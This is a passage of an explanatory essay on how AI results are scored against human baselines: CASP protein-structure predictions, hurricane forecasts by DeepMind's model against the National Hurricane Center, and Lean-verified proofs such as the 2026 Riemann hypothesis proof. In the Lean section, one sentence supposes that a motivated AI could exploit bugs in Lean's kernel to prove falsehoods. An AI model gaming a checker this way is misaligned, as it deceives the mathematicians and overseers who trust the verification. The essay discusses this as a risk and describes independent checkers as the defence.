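That comparison would be hard to repeat, because nearly everyone now uses AlphaFold. Most methods in CASP16 included some version of it, and the groups that beat the standard program did so by running it more cleverly. The best single entry for protein chains was Yang-Server, an automated server that focused on collecting related sequences for AlphaFold to use. It did slightly better than AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, mainly because it made fewer poor predictions. Human intervention no longer gives a measurable advantage on single chains.

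AlphaFold's confidence scores are also a fairly reliable guide to its errors. In one part of CASP16, groups had to pick the most accurate structure from about 8,040 candidates per target. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the structure picked using AlphaFold 2's own confidence scores was a median of about 0.02 below the best candidate, compared with about 0.05 for the best independent methods.

General-purpose coding agents are much weaker at predicting protein structures. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested whether they could do it within a fixed time. They did reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, and far worse without it. When they chose among their own attempts, they did barely better than chance.

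### When the experiment is the limit

Scores for single chains rose a little between 2020 and 2022 and hardly at all between 2022 and 2024, even though AlphaFold 3 had appeared. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think this is because predictions for most proteins already agree with the experiments about as well as the experiments' accuracy allows.

Near the top of the GDT scale, a higher score may not mean a more accurate structure, because the measured structure can contain errors. If an experiment misplaced a loop containing 10 per cent of a protein's residues by 3 ångströms and got everything else right, a perfect prediction would have 90 per cent of its residues within 1 and 2 ångströms of the measured positions and 100 per cent within 4 and 8, giving it a GDT of 95. A prediction that reproduced the experimental error would score 100.

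Errors in experimental protein structures pose a problem similar to that of grandmasters grading chess programs, but a much milder one. The errors are usually small and come more from instruments and samples than from opinion, and another laboratory can measure the protein again. In CASP16, an assessor compared the predicted and experimental structures with the raw microscope data and used the predictions to suggest possible improvements to the experimental structures of three targets.

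Repeated measurements can show the best score a prediction could achieve. One CASP16 task was to predict how water and ions arrange themselves around an RNA molecule. Two independent microscope studies of the molecule were available, and the assessors used the agreement between them to estimate this limit. All the predictions fell well below it, leaving measurable room for improvement. Most single proteins have no such second measurement, so the claim that predictions have reached the limit rests on the scores having levelled off.

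The levelling-off alone could also mean that all the groups share a weakness, since most of them run the same program. But the predictions have kept improving where they were worst, as one would expect if only the best ones had no room left to improve. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that the groups got the overall fold of every target right. The remaining errors were in details, such as irregular stretches of the chain and changes of shape caused by a neighbouring chain.

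The main difficulty was protein size. In 21 cases even the best prediction scored below 90, and 18 of these came from proteins with at least 500 residues. One of the other three structures was determined by nuclear magnetic resonance, and predictions nearly always agree less well with structures determined this way. Nobody fully understands why, and nobody can tell from a low score whether the prediction or the experiment is at fault.

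### What remains hard in structural biology

The results are much less impressive beyond single protein chains. CASP16 included several harder kinds of target:

| Target | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Proteins joined in a complex | Median score of about 0.8 out of 1 for predicting which residues touch |
| Antibodies and similar molecules bound to their targets | Poor scores for three of eight complexes |
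| RNA | Almost always inaccurate unless a related structure was known |
| Small, drug-like molecules bound to proteins | Median error of AlphaFold 3 just over 1 ångström |
| How strongly such molecules bind | Rank correlation with experiment of only 0.42 |
| Molecules with several distinct shapes | Accurate prediction of previously unknown shapes for one of ten targets |

The scores for complexes and RNA use the best prediction any group made for each target, so any single program scored lower. The leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*.

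Many of these failures come from a lack of evolutionary evidence. AlphaFold compares a protein's sequence with those of its relatives in other species. When two residues touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so these paired mutations reveal which parts of the chain are close together. An antibody and the molecule it attacks have no long shared history of paired mutations. The most successful group on these complexes generated starting positions with an older physics-based method and refined them with AlphaFold.

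Programs that predict RNA structure have few known structures to train on. In 2024 the public database of structures gained only 116 of RNA alone. The programs usually get the standard pairings between RNA's building blocks right but not the unusual ones. For one RNA target, the best prediction contained none of the six unusual pairings in the experimental structure and added one that was not there. Assemblies of several RNA molecules are even harder to predict, and *Hierarchical breakdown of RNA structure prediction in CASP16* found that even the best predictions rarely had the correct overall arrangement.

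In drug design, whether a prediction counts as a success depends heavily on the threshold. Computational specialists accept a predicted position within 2.5 ångströms of the real one. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that chemists deciding what to make next need about 1 ångström, which AlphaFold 3 achieved in roughly half the cases. The test was fairly easy, because many of the compounds resembled ones in the public database. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind, announced in February 2026 that its system more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a benchmark of unfamiliar cases. CASP16 also tested the separate problem of predicting how strongly a molecule binds, and the groups did no better when they had the experimental structures.

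Experiments may not capture every form of a molecule that changes shape, so the ground truth for checking predictions may be incomplete. One predicted structure for a piece of HIV's RNA lay between the two shapes that experimenters had observed. It could be a mistake or a real intermediate shape, and CASP had no measurement to show which.

The organisers of the 2026 round, CASP17, concentrated on these weak areas and kept only difficult kinds of single protein, such as very large ones. The results were released at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first for single proteins, for complexes overall and for immune complexes, the group that includes antibodies. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their results. These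 rankings do not show how accurate the predictions for immune complexes have become.

### How forecasters score a hurricane track

Hurricane forecasting has an easily identified human baseline, the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. Its specialists issue one every six hours for each storm in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific, giving the storm's position and strength at eight times from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the season, the Center compares each forecast with the "best track", its final reconstruction of the storm's path. The track error is the distance between the forecast and best-track positions, in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each).

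Some storms are easier to forecast than others, so an average error says little about forecasters' ability. The Center therefore also calculates skill, as Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, explain:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline is CLIPER5, a simple statistical program that extrapolates from the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms. It uses no information about the present state of the atmosphere. At 48 hours in the Atlantic in 2025, CLIPER5 had an average error of 190.6 nautical miles and the official forecasts had one of 53.4, so the official forecasts' skill was 100 × (190.6 − 53.4) / 190.6, or 72 per cent. A forecast as accurate as CLIPER5 has a skill of zero, and a less accurate one has negative skill.

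The correction for difficulty is imperfect. Between 1990 and 2009, CLIPER5's errors accounted for 67 per cent of the year-to-year variation in official errors at 24 hours but only 23 per cent at 120 hours. The baseline works better for whole seasons than for single storms.

Forecasters must be compared on identical cases. At 48 hours in the Atlantic in 2025, DeepMind's hurricane model had an average error of 41.4 nautical miles, against 49.2 for the official forecast, on the 135 forecasts for which every compared model was available. That is an advantage of 16 per cent. Using the official season average of 53.4 instead would inflate the advantage to 22 per cent, because that average includes the first two storms of the season, for which the model was not available.

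The comparison must also account for timing, because some models finish running only after the official forecast is due. For these models, the Center uses the previous run, shifted to start from the storm's current position. This keeps a model from beating the forecasters by using data that arrived too late for them.

### DeepMind's model against the official forecast

Conventional weather models solve equations for the motion of air and heat. AI models instead learn from records of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. DeepMind's hurricane model produces an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts, and the Center evaluates the average of their tracks. These are the mean errors for 2025 on identical cases, in nautical miles:

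| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Model's error relative to official | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind | Model's error relative to official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | −4% | 18.0 | 18.3 | +2% |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | −15% | 27.3 | 27.5 | +1% |
| 36 | 41.9 | 34.8 | −17% | 35.2 | 34.5 | −2% |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | −16% | 41.1 | 38.7 | −6% |
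| 60 | 62.2 | 50.8 | −18% | 46.7 | 42.0 | −10% |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | −18% | 52.6 | 45.3 | −14% |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | −2% | 77.8 | 56.7 | −27% |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | +3% | 111.9 | 87.3 | −22% |

Cangialosi and colleagues write that the model "slightly outperformed" the official Atlantic forecasts from 12 to 72 hours and excelled in the eastern Pacific from 48 to 120 hours. At 72 hours in the Atlantic, the model's error was 18 per cent smaller, but "slightly" makes more sense on the skill scale, where the official forecasts reached 72 per cent and the model 77 per cent. The difference looks small there because both were so far ahead of CLIPER5.

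The official forecasts were a strong baseline. In the Atlantic, they beat the Center's usual consensus models, which combine the results of several other models. In the eastern Pacific, 2025 was one of the Center's most accurate seasons ever, with record low errors for forecasts 24 to 120 hours ahead, yet the model was still considerably more accurate than the official forecasts at the longer lead times.

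The comparison includes fewer independent tests than the number of forecasts suggests. The 59 Atlantic cases at 120 hours came from a handful of storms, and two forecasts of the same storm six hours apart tend to go wrong together. A few very bad forecasts can also raise the average error considerably. The small differences at 96 and 120 hours in the Atlantic are best read as a tie. The advantage at intermediate times is more convincing because it appears in both oceans.

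### The 2026 season

The Center published its review of 2025 in March 2026 and will presumably publish the next one in spring 2027. Until then there are unofficial figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), DeepMind's model had smaller track errors than the official forecast up to 6 September, by as much as 30 per cent for five-day forecasts. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that it was still ahead in mid-October.

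This does not necessarily mean that the model's lead has grown. A very strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, made 2026 a busy year for storms in the Pacific and a quiet one in the Atlantic, which had ten named storms and only one hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). The combined figures for all oceans therefore come mostly from Pacific storms, and in the eastern Pacific the model's errors were already 22 to 27 per cent smaller at four and five days in 2025. Local 10's headline also suggests a more complete win than the official record for 2025 supports, since the official forecasts that year were slightly better at five days in the Atlantic and at 12 and 24 hours in the eastern Pacific.

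The single Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, struck Florida on 9 October. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, and it came closer to the actual place than the other models. The leading American and European physics-based ensembles placed the landfall too far west and at least a day too late. The company HurriLab scored the ensembles with a measure that takes the spread of the forecasts into account, the fair energy score:

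score = (average distance from the forecasts to the actual position) − ½ × (average distance between two forecasts)

Lower scores are better. If two ensembles miss by the same average distance, the second term gives a worse score to the one whose forecasts agreed more closely with one another, and so gave false confidence. All versions of DeepMind's model scored best for Isaias, followed by the European and American AI ensembles, with the physics-based ensembles well behind. One storm is not enough to establish a general ranking, but this order matches the seasonal results for track.

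### A human baseline that includes the machine

Forecasters at the Center have long used the output of many models to make the official forecast, and in 2025 they used AI models in operations for the first time. In *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, Center staff Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025) describe DeepMind's model as very useful. Forecasters could see that model's forecast when they made the official track, so when the model is more accurate, it is outperforming people who had access to its output.

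This makes the baseline harder to beat than human judgement alone would be. It also means forecasters could have reduced their average track error by copying the model more often. On 7 October 2026 they moved their forecast track for Isaias east, towards the AI forecasts, but kept it west of DeepMind's, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). This caution was reasonable because the model was only in its second season and had a short record. The results do not show how well forecasters would do without AI, or how well they might do once they know when to trust it.

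Forecasters also aim for consistency, which track error does not measure. A model's forecast can swing from one side to the other every six hours, but evacuations require a forecast that people can act on. Local 10 explains that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had by far the smallest average error, but its early forecasts jumped around. The official forecast moved gradually east and, in Franklin's view, settled on the right track sooner. A measure that combined error with consistency might shrink or erase the model's lead.

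### Where forecasters still did better

The forecasters' strongest results were for rapid intensification, when a storm's maximum winds increase by at least 30 knots (35 miles per hour) within 24 hours. For these events the Center uses the critical success index:

index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

A hit is a predicted event that happened. Correct predictions that nothing would happen don't count, because they are so common that they would dominate the score. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the official forecasts had a higher index than every model available in real time, including DeepMind's, and also detected a larger share of the events.

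This comparison covers only storms that intensified rapidly at some point. It does not penalise false alarms for other storms, so it favours forecasters who predict rapid intensification readily. The Center's other evidence partly addresses this problem because it covers all cases where rapid intensification was either happening or forecast. In those cases, the Center's average errors in the Atlantic from 2023 to 2025 were smaller than the models' at nearly every lead time. In the eastern Pacific, some models did better beyond 36 hours.

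Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in October 2025, was the Center's strongest example. Almost three days before landfall, when Melissa was only a Category 1 hurricane, the forecasters warned that it would arrive at Category 5, the highest category. They had never before forecast such a large increase in strength for so weak a storm. Their intensity forecasts for Melissa were more accurate than every model's at nearly every time range. They credit better regional models and AI ensembles with giving them the confidence to predict stronger storms, so their success was also partly due to the machines.

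Neither DeepMind's model nor the official forecast was clearly better at predicting ordinary changes in storm strength. In the Atlantic in 2025, the model had slightly smaller errors than the official forecast at lead times from 36 to 60 hours, and equal or larger errors at the others. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was better at all eight lead times. In 2026, up to early September, the model predicted intensity about as well as the forecasters did, and a consensus model that corrects for its members' recent biases did best.

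### The smoothed storm track

The best track depends partly on judgement. A hurricane's centre wobbles, and the Center's staff smooth out movements too brief to show in positions six hours apart. Even when they know exactly where the eye was at a given hour, the best track may place it 5 to 10 miles away or more if that position was not typical of the storm's path.

Nobody can therefore achieve an average error of zero without guessing how the staff will smooth the path. This matters most for short forecasts. At 12 hours in the Atlantic, the average errors of the official forecast and DeepMind's model differed by less than one nautical mile, far less than the smoothing can move a single point. At 72 hours the errors were 66 and 81 nautical miles, a difference of 15 that the smoothing cannot plausibly explain. It is not ideal that the organisation that draws the best track also issues the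 official forecast, but satellite and aircraft observations leave it little freedom to move a track that far.

Nobody knows how small track errors could become. The Center's errors in the Atlantic at 24 to 72 hours have fallen by about 75 per cent over the past couple of decades. In 2025, at least 18 per cent of the official Atlantic error at 72 hours was still avoidable, since DeepMind's program avoided it while working to the same deadline.

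### Global forecasts and the limits of predictability

Meteorologists check global forecasts by comparing the predicted temperature, wind and pressure with an "analysis" at thousands of points on a grid. The analysis is a physics-based model's estimate of the actual state of the atmosphere, based on observations. The ground truth therefore depends partly on a model, and it is least certain over regions with few instruments.

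The usual score for a single forecast is the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference. A forecast that puts a sharp storm slightly in the wrong place is penalized twice, once where it predicted the storm and once where the storm occurred. A blurred forecast is penalized less, so training a model to reduce this error makes its forecasts blurrier. For ensembles, researchers use a score with the same form as the energy score above, applied to one quantity at a time. This score does not reward blurring in the same way.

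AI models have beaten the best physics-based models on such measures. In 2023 DeepMind's GraphCast had smaller errors than the European weather centre's main model on about 90 per cent of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. In 2024 its successor, GenCast, beat the centre's ensemble forecast on 97 per cent of 1,320 combinations. Both results compare machines with other machines, because no person forecasts the whole atmosphere point by point, so hurricane-track forecasts remain the better test of machines against people.

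Better models cannot extend forecasts indefinitely, because small errors in the starting state grow. If an error doubles every day and a half, measuring the starting state ten times more accurately gains only about five days, the time an error takes to grow tenfold (about 3.3 doublings). Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that there may be a fixed limit even with nearly perfect measurements, because errors in the smallest movements of air double within minutes or hours and then spread to larger ones. Most later estimates put the limit for day-to-day weather at around two weeks. Useful forecasts currently reach about ten days, which would leave room to extend them by several more.

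AI models have reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be predicted, but they haven't settled it. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted GraphCast's starting states until its forecasts matched the weather that followed, and the forecasts stayed skilful for more than 30 days. Nobody could have issued those forecasts at the time, because the adjustments relied on knowing the outcome. The same starting states helped another AI model much less, so some of the adjustment compensated for GraphCast's own faults. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that a similar AI model failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, which is the process behind Lorenz's limit. A long skilful forecast from such a model is therefore weak evidence that the real atmosphere is predictable for a month.

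## Mathematical proofs checked by machine

Once someone has written a mathematical proof in a formal language, a program can check every step against fixed rules, without an opponent or a measurement of nature. For this reason, Manheim exempted mathematics from his prediction that people would fail to recognise superhuman systems. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis and other statements that experts had failed to prove for decades, and proof checkers verified most of the results.

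### How Lean accepts a proof

The checker that mathematicians mostly use is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics. In Lean every proposition is a type of object, and a proof is an object of that type. Checking a proof means checking that the object has the right type, as in this two-line example:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line states the theorem that, for any two propositions p and q, given a proof h of "p and q", there is a proof of "q and p". The second line builds that proof, which is a pair with a proof of q first and a proof of p second. It takes the proof of q from the right half of h and the proof of p from the left half. If the two were swapped, Lean would reject the line because it would have a proof of p where the theorem requires a proof of q.

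Longer proofs work the same way, and they can cite theorems from Mathlib, a large library of mathematics already written in Lean. People, search programs and language models can all write the steps, but only the kernel, a small part of Lean, can accept them. It checks each step without information about who wrote it or an overview of the argument. Its result therefore means the same thing at any level of difficulty, unlike a grandmaster's grades for a chess program, and does not depend on whether a person could have found the proof or can follow it.

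### What people still have to check

The largest test of this procedure so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Under the hypothesis, which dates from 1859, all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and this placement of its zeros gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean code that he had made with the company's model Claude. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after checking that the formal statement is correct, that the code compiles, that it proves that statement, and that the proof is valid.

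Computers can do the last three checks, but the first needs someone who knows number theory to read Mathlib's statement and agree that it is what Riemann meant. Experts had done so carefully. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the statement in full. In words, the statement is that if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is ½. The negative even numbers are the well-understood zeros. Zeta has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the statement leaves that point out.

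Alpöge's release also proves the corresponding hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, which it states in its own wording. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines that wording clause by clause. In two of the statements, a "greater than" sign excludes zeros that lie on a different line. With "greater than or equal to", those statements would have been false, so no valid proof could have existed. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof.

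An OpenAI model produced a proof that the quantum version of Yang–Mills theory, the kind of theory physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei, exists as a consistent mathematical object. OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five physicists, who reported their findings in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). They found the formal theorem slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They then wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. The proof checker Lean could not have detected the fault, because the weaker theorem was true and its proof was valid.

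Other mismatches matter less. According to Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a blog post hostile to the AI proof, critics found vacuous intermediate definitions in Alpöge's code. But the final statement about zeta uses only Mathlib's definitions, so a vacuous intermediate definition cannot weaken it. If a later step had needed that definition to have content, Lean's kernel would have rejected the step. Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), cites three researchers who argue that a Lean formalisation did not correspond to the written proof. In such a case the written proof may be wrong, but the theorem that Lean checked is still true.

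People also have to check the axioms, the statements a proof assumes without proving. An author could add an axiom that asserts the conclusion, and Lean would accept the result. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and Sutherland found only the three standard ones. These let mathematicians treat equivalent propositions as equal, pick an element from any non-empty collection, and treat related objects as equal after grouping them into classes.

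The kernel itself could be faulty. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that past bugs in Lean's kernel allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining weaknesses to prove something false. The defence is to check the same proof with programs written by different people, so that an error would have to get past all of them. Sutherland exported the Riemann proof as a 62-gigabyte file. One independent checker, written in another programming language, accepted it after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. A second, con-leche, accepted all 1.47 million of the proof's declarations in just over three minutes, and comes with a formal proof, relative to ordinary set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. Aaronson also notes that nobody has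 yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one have failed.

### Old proofs, new errors

AI agents have formalised theorems that people had already proved. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. On 26 October Axiom Math announced a machine-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human proof takes up about 15,000 pages, and dozens of agents directed by Axiom's staff formalised it in 24 days.

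That is more than 600 pages a day. By comparison, a team led by Georges Gonthier finished formalising one component of the classification in 2012, after six years of work. The original proof of that component was 255 pages long. Gonthier's team had to build much of the underlying library first, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but better libraries alone can hardly explain such a large difference.

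Axiom's work also exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, and the theorem still held. Referees had missed them, so the machine check was stricter than the best human checking had been. The work is weaker evidence of machines' ability to discover proofs, since human mathematicians had supplied the arguments.

### Why FrontierMath stopped measuring

Lean can verify a proof of any difficulty, but a fixed set of problems can't measure further progress once models solve nearly all of them. In 2025, Epoch AI's eight human teams together solved about 35 per cent of the FrontierMath questions they were given, more than the best model of the time. By September 2026, models had reached 94 per cent on the benchmark, according to the writer Benjamin Todd.

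At that level the benchmark no longer separates strong models well. On 300 questions, the difference between 94 and 96 per cent is six answers, which could easily be luck, and a few of the remaining questions may have mistakes in the answer key. Even with a perfect key, FrontierMath could only test problems that their authors were able to solve, because a program checks each response against the author's number or other definite answer. A model with full marks can do what specialists in many subjects can do between them, which no single person can match, but the score cannot show that the model can do mathematics beyond the reach of every specialist.

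Open problems remove this limit because a proof can be checked without an answer key. They are awkward to use as a scale, though, because each problem yields at most one success, and finding a proof again once it is public shows little.

### The human record on an open problem

For an open problem, the human baseline is the record of failed attempts by experts. For the Riemann hypothesis, that record starts with Riemann, who put the problem aside after some "fleeting vain attempts". Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that people claim new proofs every year and that almost all are wrong.

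More recent problems can also have a substantial record of human work. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed their conjecture about polynomials and quantum computers in 2009. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson recalls a flawed attempt at a proof in 2019, many proofs of special cases, and graduate students who built their whole research programmes around the conjecture.

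This baseline is rough because nobody records how many people tried or how hard. An old problem may have stayed open because few experts cared about it. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), one of the mathematicians behind some earlier AI results says an expert could have matched that kind of result with a few months' work. Those results were small improvements to known constructions, which a search program can score directly. Problems such as the Riemann hypothesis are a much better baseline, because generations of specialists have had strong reasons to try to solve them.

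AI laboratories publish their successes but rarely a full list of their attempts, so nobody outside them can calculate a success rate. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that a research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude did improve a known bound on the share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis, and without that result the company might never have mentioned the attempt. When OpenAI released a large set of proofs in October, Aaronson was surprised that his own conjecture was missing and assumed that the company had tried to prove it.

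### The proofs of autumn 2026

The five results below differ considerably in how much people contributed and in who checked them.

| Result | Who directed the work | What the machine contributed | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge, Anthropic | Much of the argument, during months of work with him | Lean and several independent checkers |
| Existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory | OpenAI | The proof | Lean, and five physicists who tested the formal statement |
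| VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic and, separately, OpenAI | In Anthropic's case, the discovery, the paper and the Lean code | Lean |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | David Turturean and Jim Halverson, Physical Superintelligence | The proof, from an internal Claude model inside the company's research software | Lean, and experts who read and understood it |
| Minimum spanning trees in linear time | Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song | The main ideas | The three authors |

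Alpöge says that he wanted to combine two ideas from a simplified setting and guided the work to the matching situation in the real problem, and that Claude then far outpaced him. One of Claude's suggestions, about the length of a chain of constructions, astonished him. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasts these months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof therefore shows what a strong number theorist and a machine can do together, while the October results are better evidence of the machine's own ability.

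VP ≠ VNP is also mainly the machine's work. Leslie Valiant's conjecture of 1979 compares two formulas that look almost the same. For a table of four numbers with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, they are:

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For larger tables, both formulas add up products that take one number from each row and column. Only the determinant gives some of the products a minus sign, and these signs make it easy to compute. Valiant conjectured that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an n × n table in a polynomial number of steps, meaning at most a fixed power of n.

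In Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, he compares the two proofs, which Anthropic and OpenAI released on the same day, 23 November. Anthropic's shows that the number of steps is at least

2<sup>c(log n)^(4/3)</sup> = n<sup>c(log n)^(1/3)</sup>

for some constant c. The power of n on the right grows without limit, so no fixed power is enough. It grows very slowly, however: if c is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, the power reaches 10 only when n is 2<sup>1000</sup>. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which makes it a little weaker. The best known method takes about 2<sup>n</sup> steps, so the true cost could still be far above either bound.

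Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's researchers helped only to improve the presentation of the 70-page paper. The Lean version has about 73,000 lines. No human mathematician had checked the proof when the company posted it. Usually, people check a proof first, and very few proofs are ever written in Lean.

According to the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, if a polynomial of degree d takes yes-or-no inputs and its value varies enough, then at least one input has a noticeable influence on the value. The new proof shows that this influence is at least roughly 1/d<sup>6</sup>. An ordinary computer can then imitate a quantum one by repeatedly reading the most influential input until the answer is nearly certain. Quantum computers therefore cannot answer yes-or-no questions with vastly fewer reads than ordinary computers on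 most random inputs. Aaronson does not know how much the company's software added to the Claude model's abilities.

Khanna, Putterman and Song's algorithm finds the links with the lowest total weight that connect all the points of a network. Aaronson quotes them as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they then verified, simplified and clarified those ideas. The algorithm runs in time proportional to the size of the network. Any correct algorithm has to read the whole network, so none can be faster by more than a constant factor.

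A proof can show that a result is optimal, which a contest or a measurement of nature rarely can. OpenAI published another example on 24 November, about how the work needed to multiply two n × n tables of numbers grows with n. The schoolbook method takes about n<sup>3</sup> steps, and researchers had been lowering the exponent since the late 1960s. OpenAI had lowered it to 9/4 in October, and the company's November paper proved that no lower exponent is possible.

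### Human proofs announced at the same time

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil's *Hurried Announcement* (2026) released another draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Masullo had worked on it for 12 years, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026). The number theorist Brian Conrad had been checking the 940-page manuscript for months, and Vakil wrote that it was looking good so far. Number 10 quotes Conrad as calling it still "undergoing major revision". Within hours, according to Torres, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

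If Masullo's draft holds up after repairs, it will show that the best humans could prove the Riemann hypothesis at almost the same time as the machine-assisted effort. The machine-assisted proof would still be the first that anyone could certify, and it took months, while Masullo's took years. If the draft fails, all human attempts without machines will have failed so far. Either way, the machine-assisted proof would not be a victory of machines over people working alone, because Alpöge is an expert who had prepared for the problem since he was a student.

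A machine's proof may also use ideas from people who took no part in producing it. In September OpenAI announced that its model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can break down, with speeds becoming infinite at some points. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denies this. Lean certified the proof, but this does not establish where its central idea came from. The Yang–Mills committee found that OpenAI's submission on that problem did not properly credit the earlier work on which it rests.

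Aaronson thinks humans would very likely have proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture given some more years, and the same is probably true of several of the other problems. The results show that machines now solve some famous problems before the experts do. They don't show that the experts could never have solved them, but superhuman performance doesn't require that.

### What a certificate cannot score

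Lean would accept a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis just as it accepts the two-line example above. Acceptance does not show whether the theorem matters, whether the proof explains why it is true, or whether anyone can build on it.

Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, and Alpöge released none of them. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. Torres reports that the mathematician Terence Tao places the proof at the far end of a range from proofs people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean. If Masullo's much shorter argument is correct, it may teach number theorists more, although the two certificates would be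 equally good.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has worked for many years on the Unique Games Conjecture, described a similar problem when OpenAI proved the conjecture in October. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. In messages that her husband quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she called OpenAI's paper impossible to read without AI help. She said that important claims were scattered through it, citations were often irrelevant, and the central construction was like nothing she knew. She still suspected that there might be a proof based on a more natural construction, though a proof checker would not rate it any higher.

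Some of these faults may be easy to fix. Gasarch reports that Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, asked Claude for a more readable version of the Unique Games proof and got one. Four researchers have already written an exposition of the Aaronson–Ambainis proof. So people can understand some machine proofs, and machines can help explain them, though readers still have to judge whether the explanations are good.

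Theory is harder to judge than exposition. For more than two decades, the Geometric Complexity Theory programme had tried to separate the permanent from the determinant with tools from algebraic geometry, as a first step towards a much harder problem. Anthropic's proof uses almost none of these tools. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow writes that he cannot say what the result means for the programme's future. The programme may prove more valuable than Anthropic's proof if its tools help to solve other problems, but the certificate for VP ≠ VNP is evidence only of the proof's success.

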